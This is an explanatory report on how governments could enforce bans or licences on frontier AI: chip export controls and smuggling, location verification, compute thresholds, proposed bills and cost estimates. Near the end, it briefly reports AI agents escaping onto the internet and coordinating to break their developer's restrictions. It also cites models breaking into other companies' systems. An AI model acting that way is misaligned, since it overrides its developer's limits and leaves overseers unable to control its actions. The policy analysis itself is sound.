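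Researchers would have less reason to break a ban if they could not publish their results, raise money or use a large data centre. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects that criminalising the research would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence.

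### Chips, data centres and people

A frontier training run needs a huge number of specialised chips in one or a few places. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, with about 946 megawatts of computing equipment. That is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) finds that the supply chain for advanced AI chips is more concentrated than the one for uranium. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. The chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Advanced AI chips are also less than one in 400,000 of all chips,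 so controlling them could leave almost all other electronics buyers unaffected.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to *AI chips*, a dataset from the American research group Epoch AI. One of China's largest AI data centres, built by Huawei in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. This concentration helps a regulator, but the amount of compute to track is growing fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so if the same share of it kept reaching unauthorised users, the new compute they received each quarter would double at the same pace.

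Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest companies. Koonin counts hundreds of institutions in dozens of countries, but many of their models are well behind the frontier. Belfield's figure is therefore the better guide to how many developers could train the next frontier model, though Koonin's better reflects how many could train a useful model at all.

Algorithm research needs far less equipment. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s (an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022), or about 10<sup>21</sup> operations in total. Eight H100s running at typical efficiency could perform that many operations in about four days, but would need about 1,000 years for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the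 threshold in the US Senate bill. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips in the world.

However, many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so a researcher who wants to improve frontier models eventually needs more chips and becomes easier to find. Relevant researchers are also fairly scarce. Scher puts their number in the tens of thousands, although estimates range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. But AI systems may soon do most of this research, and copying a system is much easier than training a scientist. The number of capable actors would then score High.

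Better algorithms could also weaken the control on training. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, but if the method worked at frontier scale, a developer would no longer need one enormous, visible site.

### What an outsider can see

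Koonin argues that AI development is harder to detect than nuclear or biological weapons work. An enrichment plant has distinctive equipment, and a biological weapons programme may order suspicious DNA or vaccinate its own soldiers. But Koonin writes that training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster looks the same as running a weather forecast.

That example is much smaller than a frontier model. BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. Colossus 2 can draw more than 6,000 times as much. Satellites can detect the heat from a site that size, and the electricity company knows how much power it uses, but neither the heat nor the power use shows whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

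Cloud companies can see more because they record how customers use their chips. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Suppose a company runs 1,000 large jobs, 10 of them AI training, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag about 59 jobs, of which only nine or ten would be AI training. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when customers disguise their jobs. It also can't tell licensed from unlicensed training, so an inspector would still have to compare the flagged jobs with a list of licences.

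### The chip licence already in force

American export controls are already a licensing regime for one input to AI. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. At first the government refused nearly all such sales, so the licence worked as a ban. In December 2025, the government began allowing sales of one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences and looks for violations. A bill summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give it $414.2 million, more than twice the $191 million it had in 2025. The bureau would spend only part of that on AI chip controls, because it also controls exports of many other goods. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*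 describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute but a third of China's. The licence requirement kept the great majority of chips from prohibited buyers, but China still got a large part of its compute through smuggling.

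Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It added up alleged cases of diversion and adjusted for undetected ones, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the probable number of sellers in China by the quantity each one handled, which gave about 700,000. The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates by two other groups fall within Epoch AI's range for the total but do not independently confirm it, because one group supplied part of the method and the other built on the first group's work.

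Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling that, unlike the indictments, does not depend on enforcement. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is not proof of smuggling, because countries often record the same trade differently. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports a higher claim by analysts, of up to 1.5 million chips.

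In the largest prosecution, several employees of the American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, are accused of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The indictment says that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone. In Singapore, the head of the cloud company Aperia has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties for export violations are rising, while the government has slowed its training for exporters.

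Another investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them when it checked in late 2025, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered China under the new licences. American policy is not the only reason this lawful trade is small, because China has also discouraged some purchases of American chips.

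Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was taking place. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said that no company could stop smuggling alone, and described new compliance posts and software for tracking chips. He did not tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, called the affair at least a "massive compliance failure" and warned against leaving enforcement to private companies. Boeing posed a similar difficulty, since the company that knows most about the product also profits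 from selling it.

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips lawfully by renting them in other countries. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half of the AI compute available to China. An interim rule issued on 16 November 2026 limits such rentals, according to McGuire and the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule also requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It reduces the number of permissive countries but gives a small bureau much more trade to examine.

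Chips escape controls more easily than plutonium, although fewer companies make them. Companies buy chips by the million, and a chip may pass through several firms before anyone switches it on. Chinese law does not forbid selling them, so dealers there can advertise. A few missing chips are also of little use to anyone, whereas a regulator would treat a few missing kilograms of plutonium as an emergency.

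### Finding a chip after its sale

Regulators could track chips more closely by checking their locations. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, who had studied five kinds of location check with two colleagues. The three researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only two qualified. One is to send an inspector. The other is to send the chip a coded message from a trusted server and time its reply.

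Timing works because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. In simulations of more than 10 million combinations of costs and conditions, inspectors never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

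Investigators would still have to find out why a chip had stopped responding, since it might have broken, been switched off or been moved to China. Inspectors could check a random sample of the rest. If 3% of chips were not where a registry listed them, a sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. That would quickly show that chips were being diverted, but not where they had gone. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks.

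### How far behind are the free models?

A chip licence helps least with copying, because a government can't recall published weights. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026. Epoch AI, using its index of many tests, found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

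*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by 4–6 months when the questions were public and 8–10 months when they were private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so three months probably understates the lag in practical work. By the measure in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, though, the gap narrowed from a peak of nearly 10 months in December 2024 to 2–3.5 months by mid-2026.

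A licence that bound only closed developers would therefore delay an ability's general release by a few months to a year. The delay might be longer if the licence also bound companies that publish their models' weights. Those companies are few and also need large data centres, so training a new open-weight model is much easier to control than running one that has already been released.

Distillation is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It lets a company narrow the gap with the stronger model without obtaining its weights. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of doing this on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that one American official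 considered it the main reason Chinese models were catching up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Either way, a licensed developer that sells access to its model also gives rivals some of the means to imitate it.

### Why a fixed threshold catches less

The compute needed to match a given model keeps falling. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a nearly threefold drop each year. The rate is probably higher now that AI systems do part of the research. The price of using a model falls even faster. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that the price of a fixed level of performance had been falling by a factor of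 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and a law requires a licence at that level. If the compute needed for that ability halves every eight months, a developer could reproduce it with an eighth as much compute after two years and a sixty-fourth as much after four. Both models would be below the threshold, so neither would need a licence.

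Ansari lists other reasons training compute can be a poor measure of a model's capability. A developer can improve an existing model with little extra compute, distil a stronger one, enlarge a smaller one after its initial training, or let a model use more compute when it answers a question. A threshold based only on the first training run doesn't account for any of these methods.

A fixed threshold also catches more models of other kinds over time. The compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, so a run that matched the frontier two years ago is about a sixteenth the size of a frontier run today. Many ordinary models will eventually exceed a limit meant for exceptional ones. Belfield would raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few companies. In the example above, after two years, a threshold that kept pace with the frontier would be 128 times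 the compute then needed for the original dangerous ability. Raising the threshold makes sense if the danger comes mainly from abilities that nobody has seen before. If the concern is one particular ability, such as help with making a pathogen, the threshold would have to fall, and the licence would cover more developers every year.

### Can a restriction be enforced?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that falling training costs would make licensing ineffective. Malicious developers could ignore the requirement, and the knowledge needed to build a model was already widespread. They estimated that training Falcon, then one of the best open models, would cost less than $1 million. As costs fell, governments would need ever more surveillance to enforce the rules, so licensing would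 provide "a few years of time" at most.

Their argument holds for a fixed level of ability. But the most capable models now require much larger and more expensive data centres than before, so their developers are still few enough to supervise. The historical fall they cited was also slower than the recent one. The compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months.

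Koonin's objection is broader. Bank supervisors have power over banks because a bank needs a charter and access to the central bank, but an AI company that disliked its supervisors could move abroad or publish its model. Koonin also expects that states would break a treaty whenever it became too burdensome. Voters would tire of a rule that held back medicine and farming, which makes AI politically harder to restrict than nuclear weapons. Koonin still supports confidential reporting by American developers and agreements on narrow subjects, such as AI for designing biological weapons.

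Belfield replies that AI supervisors can use chips the way bank supervisors use charters. A company or country that refused inspection would lose its chip supply, and it could not rely on a stockpile for long because chips go out of date within a few years. This answers Koonin on frontier training if the countries that make the chips act together. It is a much weaker answer for research that needs only eight chips, or for a model that people have already downloaded.

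Belfield's comparison with uranium has also become less convincing in one respect. In 2024 Belfield described chip smuggling as relatively small and insignificant, but Epoch AI now estimates that smuggled chips provide a third of China's compute. China still has about a tenth of the world's compute, though, and Belfield's estimate that China was years from replacing foreign chips has held up so far.

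A treaty would be harder to verify than a domestic licence because the checks that would matter most between rivals are not yet usable, according to Ansari's review of 20 hardware checks. One such check is a meter inside each chip that counts its operations. Governments could already use cloud companies' billing records, power readings and visits to data centres. One design would add 10,000 small security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, together about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Each block would count down an allowance and stop the chip from working when it ran out.

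The meter would be small but slow to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. If work began now, the system would be usable between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and other countries may have learned to make advanced chips by then. Existing chips already count operations, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

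Scher lists 28 ways to check restrictions on research, and the most promising ones for detecting secret projects depend on people. Insiders could report violations for a reward, as they do under an American anti-fraud programme for finance that has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could work permanently at AI companies, as they do at American nuclear plants. Software could search a company's code for forbidden research without showing it to a foreign inspector. Several other proposals, including lie detectors and monitoring researchers' computers, would be intrusive, and Scher accepts that some may prove undesirable.

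Inspection between states is the weakest part of the case for control. Armies and businesses use the same chips and often the same models, which puts AI close to what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, where rivals almost never reach agreements. Belfield would limit inspectors to checking randomly chosen chips for tampering, a narrow form of access like that in the 1987 missile treaty. That could make inspection more acceptable, but the hardware it requires does not yet meet the necessary standard.

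Belfield's case for controlling frontier training depends on greater compute continuing to produce better models, developers still needing large concentrations of chips, and the countries that make the chips continuing to cooperate. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if training spread across many small sites or algorithms improved sharply. Koonin's claim that no restriction on development can hold requires either that dangerous models be within reach of developers with little equipment or that powerful states refuse any inspection that would expose their large sites. Developers with little equipment can already run many models and do much of the research, but they can't train frontier models.

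Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also holds only if the benefits of delay are smaller than the harms of the surveillance and concentration of power that would come with it. Someone who accepted all their figures could still favour licensing if a few more years would give researchers time to make the models safer, or hospitals and power companies time to strengthen their defences.

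## What would it take to enforce a ban or a licence on frontier AI?

Enforcing a ban or a licence on frontier AI would cost a government little as long as only a few companies train the models and run them on their own servers. Such a company can switch a model off within hours, and everyone who uses it over the internet then loses access. The cost would rise steeply if many more developers could train an equivalent model. Governments have already tried an export licence, a privacy order and a registration system, and legislators have proposed much stricter rules.

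### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the American AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safety guardrails. The bypass could have let someone use the models to find unknown security flaws and write working code to exploit them.

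Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. The department withdrew the order after 18 days.

The government stopped two of the world's most capable AI systems by sending a letter, without using inspectors. Anthropic and its customers bore nearly all of the cost. If a model earns $10 billion a year, for example, its owner loses about $490 million in sales when it is unavailable for 18 days.

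The order set up a licence but worked as a ban, and Americans lost access to the models too, although its terms did not cover them. An internet address shows roughly where a computer is but not the user's nationality. Suppose a model has 10 million users, a tenth of them foreign, and an identity check catches 99% of the foreigners. The company would still serve 10,000 foreigners illegally, so the only safe way to comply is to switch the model off. Time to build better identity checks would have reduced the problem, as would a licence based on the type of customer. The exemption for trusted partners was a step towards such a licence.

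The order applied to one company, so its customers could turn to a rival's model the same day. Restricting a single supplier therefore achieves little unless its rivals lack the dangerous ability. The government seems to have recognised this. On 26 June, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

The low cost also depended on Anthropic's cooperation, since a company that fought the order in court might have kept its models running in the meantime. The law firm Mayer Brown considered the order's legal basis novel. The department had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate such access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

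### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data through ChatGPT. The authority objected to the way OpenAI had collected training data and to the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked visitors with Italian internet addresses and restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their personal data in training.

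In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

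The timing suggests that many programmers soon found a way around the block, although some may have returned to their old methods. Kreitmeir and Raschky's later, larger analysis of more than 36,000 programmers also makes the size of the loss less certain. It found that less experienced Italians produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

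A VPN costs a few dollars a month, and Italians risked very little by using one because the order applied to OpenAI rather than its users. Such a block can reduce casual use, but it won't stop someone who wants the model for a serious crime. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown left no foreign version for a VPN user to reach.

Italy had less control over DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The same authority ordered DeepSeek's chatbot blocked in January 2025. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the model's weights, which DeepSeek had already published.

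### Registration in China

China has required a form of licence for public AI services since August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered, 238 of them that year.

The developer does much of the testing itself. Under a technical standard published in 2024, it needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a random sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Officials can ask for changes before they accept the registration.

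Services have to display their registration details, so an unregistered one is fairly easy to spot. It is much harder to check whether a registered model still behaves as it did in the tests. Some Chinese users also reach unregistered American models through VPNs or resellers.

China's registration system is a weak precedent for licensing frontier AI. Its tests focus on content, including political content, and it exempts models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. A developer can therefore train a model of any size without registering it. The system does show that a government can put hundreds of services through a compulsory check without stopping the industry.

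### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The strictest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It would ban some systems permanently, pause work on others and then license them.

The permanent ban covers superintelligence, which the bill defines as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar, including systems that only matched human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so.

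The difference between matching and exceeding people could matter very soon. On the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. That term usually means AI that matches human abilities across most tasks. To apply either definition, a regulator would also have to decide which tasks count and which humans to compare the model with.

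The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill lists six such traits, and a system needs only one to be banned. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, break into computers and modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

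The ban on possession could greatly increase the number of offenders. If an open-weight model had one of the banned traits, everyone who kept a copy would be breaking the law. Prosecutors could concentrate on large developers, but police would still have the same kind of task as in enforcing a ban on drug possession, and copies of a model are much easier to hide than drugs.

Work on advanced systems, defined as those trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, would stop immediately. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. Opponents could therefore prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department, much as Congress has prevented the FDA from considering applications to start pregnancies with edited embryos.

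After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call. Reactor licensing similarly requires one approval to build and another to operate.

The sponsors proposed up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which would presumably mean closing them down. Officials might hesitate to close a company whose models hospitals and banks depend on, so the department would also need smaller sanctions.

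### Would it ban models that people already use?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw existing models, based on its sponsors' own description of them. The sponsors said in a press release that today's models can break into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits.

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so an engineer could face prosecution for going ahead with a model that later showed a forbidden trait.

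Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs. This answers the objection that the bill would end AI altogether, but leaves open the objection that it covers the leading models. The sponsors' summary has a better answer, which is that the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company might then keep its model if it could remove those capabilities. Supporters could also argue that the bill should cover existing models if they are already dangerous. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' systems.

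Schlangen's objection to the wording still seems right. A model that can find a security flaw to repair it can usually find one to exploit it, so removing the ability would also remove a lawful use. If nearly every advanced model has at least one banned trait, few companies could build one that the department was allowed to approve, and the licensing half of the bill would have little effect. The sponsors could avoid this by setting a measurable level for each trait, such as success on a specified set of tests.

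Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Representative Ro Khanna has proposed a temporary ban on it, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). The Sanders–Casar bill mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it.

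A ban limited to recursive self-improvement would not affect most users, but it would be hard to enforce from outside. Programmers at AI companies already use AI for much of their work, so an inspector would have to decide when AI had gone from assisting with the work to automating it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's help with research. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to make that estimate, and a regulator would need at least as much access to every company it supervised.

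### Testing, conformity checks and a British bill

The bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, S. 2938, is much closer to an ordinary licence. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers of the largest models to take part before deployment. The programme would also look for superintelligence, which the bill defines but does not ban. The definition requires several traits, including long periods of autonomous work and human-level performance in most tasks, so it would cover far fewer systems than a definition that requires only one trait from a list.

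The U.S. Senate bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million for each day of a violation, and courts could impose more. A year at the minimum would total $365 million, which would ruin a small company but might be an acceptable expense for one that earned billions from an untested model.

The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, bans some uses of AI and requires checks on others. Since February 2025 it has banned practices such as social scoring and most emotion recognition at work, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. High-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, need a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the law's requirements. For most of these uses, the provider does the assessment itself. This saves the state money but creates the same conflict of interest as letting Boeing's employees approve Boeing's designs.

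Under the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, a developer must notify the European Commission when a model's training reaches 10<sup>25</sup> operations, then assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need permission to train or release the model, so the rule is closer to a general permit with notice than to a specific permit. The Commission can restrict a model or remove it from the market after its release.

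In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a bill against superintelligence. The government opposes a ban, and a bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law unless the government gives it time in Parliament.

| Measure | Banned outright | Needs a check or approval | Main penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Superintelligence and any system with a precursor trait | Advanced AI, from 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Up to 20 years in prison | Introduced September 2026 |
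| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Deployment without taking part in tests | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | At least $1 million a day | Sent to committee September 2025; no further action by June 2026 |
| AI Act (EU) | Certain uses, such as social scoring | High-risk uses; notice for models from 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | In force since August 2024, applying in stages |

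The EU planned to apply most of its rules for high-risk AI from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

Both American bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass from the start, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and describes superintelligence as a race that the United States must win.

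### Who would do the work?

No existing agency has the staff and the legal powers to license frontier AI. The bodies that come closest are small, and two of them have no power to stop a release.

| Body | Present work | Budget or staff | Power to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (US) | Export licences for chips and many other goods | $191 million (2025); $414.2 million proposed for 2027 | Disputed |
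| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Voluntary tests of models | Up to $10 million (2024, under an earlier name) | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Tests and safety research | About £66 million a year | No |
| AI Office (EU) | Supervising general-purpose models | More than 125 staff (2025) | Yes, through the Commission |

Besides funding, a new regulator would need people who can evaluate the most advanced models, and AI companies pay those people far more than governments usually do. The regulator could easily end up relying on the developers' own engineers, as the FAA relies on engineers employed by aircraft manufacturers.

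### A rough estimate of the cost

This rough estimate is meant to show the order of magnitude of the cost and what drives it. Suppose ten companies train frontier models at three sites each, for a total of 30 sites. The US nuclear regulator spends $7.2 million a year per operating reactor, including reviews of new designs. At its hourly rate, that would pay for about 11 full-time staff. If an AI site took as much work, supervising all 30 would cost $216 million a year.

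The regulator would also need people to test models and look for unlicensed training. A testing body the size of Britain's would add about $90 million. Including the Bureau of Industry and Security's whole proposed budget would add $414 million, although the bureau would spend only part of it on AI. The total is about $720 million a year, less than the nuclear regulator's budget. Preventing one $200 billion catastrophe every 280 years would offset that cost.

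International nuclear inspectors spend only about €115,000 a year per facility, because they mainly check records and materials. At that rate, inspecting 30 AI sites would cost about €3.5 million a year. That would pay for counting chips and inspecting seals, but not for judging whether a new model was safe.

The number of sites matters even more if the government wants to control a particular ability rather than the frontier. Suppose the compute needed for that ability halves every eight months, as in the earlier example, and that each halving doubles the number of sites that could produce it. The table shows the cost of supervising those sites, first at the nuclear rate and then at $525,000 per site, the amount the American medicines programme spends per registered factory.

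| | Now | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed, compared with now | 1 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Sites that could produce the ability | 30 | 240 | 1,920 |
| Cost at $7.2 million a site | $216 million | $1.7 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Cost at $525,000 a site | $16 million | $126 million | $1.0 billion |
| Chance of at least one violation a year, if each site has a 1% chance | 26% | 91% | Nearly 100% |

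At the nuclear rate, the cost after four years is about 70% of what the federal government spends on enforcing drug laws. At the medicines rate, the cost stays manageable. At either rate, a violation at one or more sites is almost certain. More money could lower the chance of a violation at each site, but with 1,920 sites, that chance would have to be below about 0.016% to keep the overall risk at 26%.

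The weakest assumption is that the number of capable sites doubles with each halving, which nobody has measured. The number would grow more slowly if computing power stayed concentrated in a few companies, and faster if cheap chips spread widely. A threshold that rose with the frontier would keep the number near 30 but leave older abilities uncontrolled.

A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations already covers much more than the frontier. A training run on about 3,500 H100 chips could reach it in three months. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had computing power equivalent to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough for more than 6,000 such runs at once. Most of those chips are in large data centres, so there are far fewer than 6,000 places to inspect. But one site as large as Colossus 2 could hold about 200 of these runs, so inspectors would have to know what its chips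 were doing as well as where they were.

A ban on training would still require inspections, because data centres would go on running existing models and inspectors would have to check that none was secretly training a new one. The government would save the cost of reviewing licence applications, but it would still pay for monitoring and would lose the fees it could have charged licence holders.

The estimate excludes compliance costs, which could easily exceed its total. If a company has invested $10 billion in a data centre and needs a 10% annual return, a three-month wait for approval costs it $250 million. Its share of the $216 million for site supervision would be less than a tenth of that. The company could reduce the loss by using the chips for something else while it waited.

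### The case for each approach

A ban makes most sense if nobody knows how to show that a superintelligent system is safe. A licensing office would then have to approve or reject applications it had no reliable way to assess, under pressure from companies that had already spent billions. A ban would involve no applications, so the regulator would not depend on applicants for fees or expertise. An employee who saw a forbidden training run could also report it without knowing the terms of a licence. Scharre and Lamberth's finding that complete weapons bans usually outlast partial ones gives this argument some support.

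To have these advantages, a ban needs a line that people can recognise. A limit on training compute is fairly clear before a run begins. But people can't tell whether a system exceeds human ability in most domains until someone has built and tested it, and experts may still disagree. A ban would therefore probably need a compute limit as well as a definition of superintelligence, and the limit would stop some harmless work. Companies would have a strong incentive to lobby over where the government set it.

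Licensing gives the government information that a ban would not. Companies can be slow to notice problems in their own systems. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. An outside inspector visiting once a month would probably have missed this, so a licence could require continuous monitoring and prompt reports as well as access for inspectors.

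Many developers might accept a licence willingly. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for more government oversight, according to Cappelletti. Fees could pay for the system, since ten companies splitting $720 million would each pay $72 million, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier data centre. Large companies may also welcome a licence because it would burden smaller competitors more, so their support does not prove that the rules would be strict enough.

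A licence is much less useful if its tests miss the most serious dangers. The 737 MAX was fully certified, but Boeing, which understood the aircraft best, had withheld the information the regulator most needed. If an approved AI model later caused a disaster, the government would have endorsed it.

The third option is to ban training above a compute ceiling and license training below it. As with Britain's cloning ban, the same inspectors could enforce both rules, because anyone measuring compute for a licence would also see whether a company had exceeded the ceiling. The regulator would not have to judge systems it does not understand, and companies could keep selling and improving models below the ceiling.

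This arrangement would give licensed companies the best opportunity to cheat, because they would already have the chips and the staff. A company could divide a large training run into several smaller ones, or train a model just under the ceiling and improve it afterwards. The ceiling would also have to keep falling as algorithms improved. Companies would oppose each reduction, because they could do less and less training in their expensive data centres.

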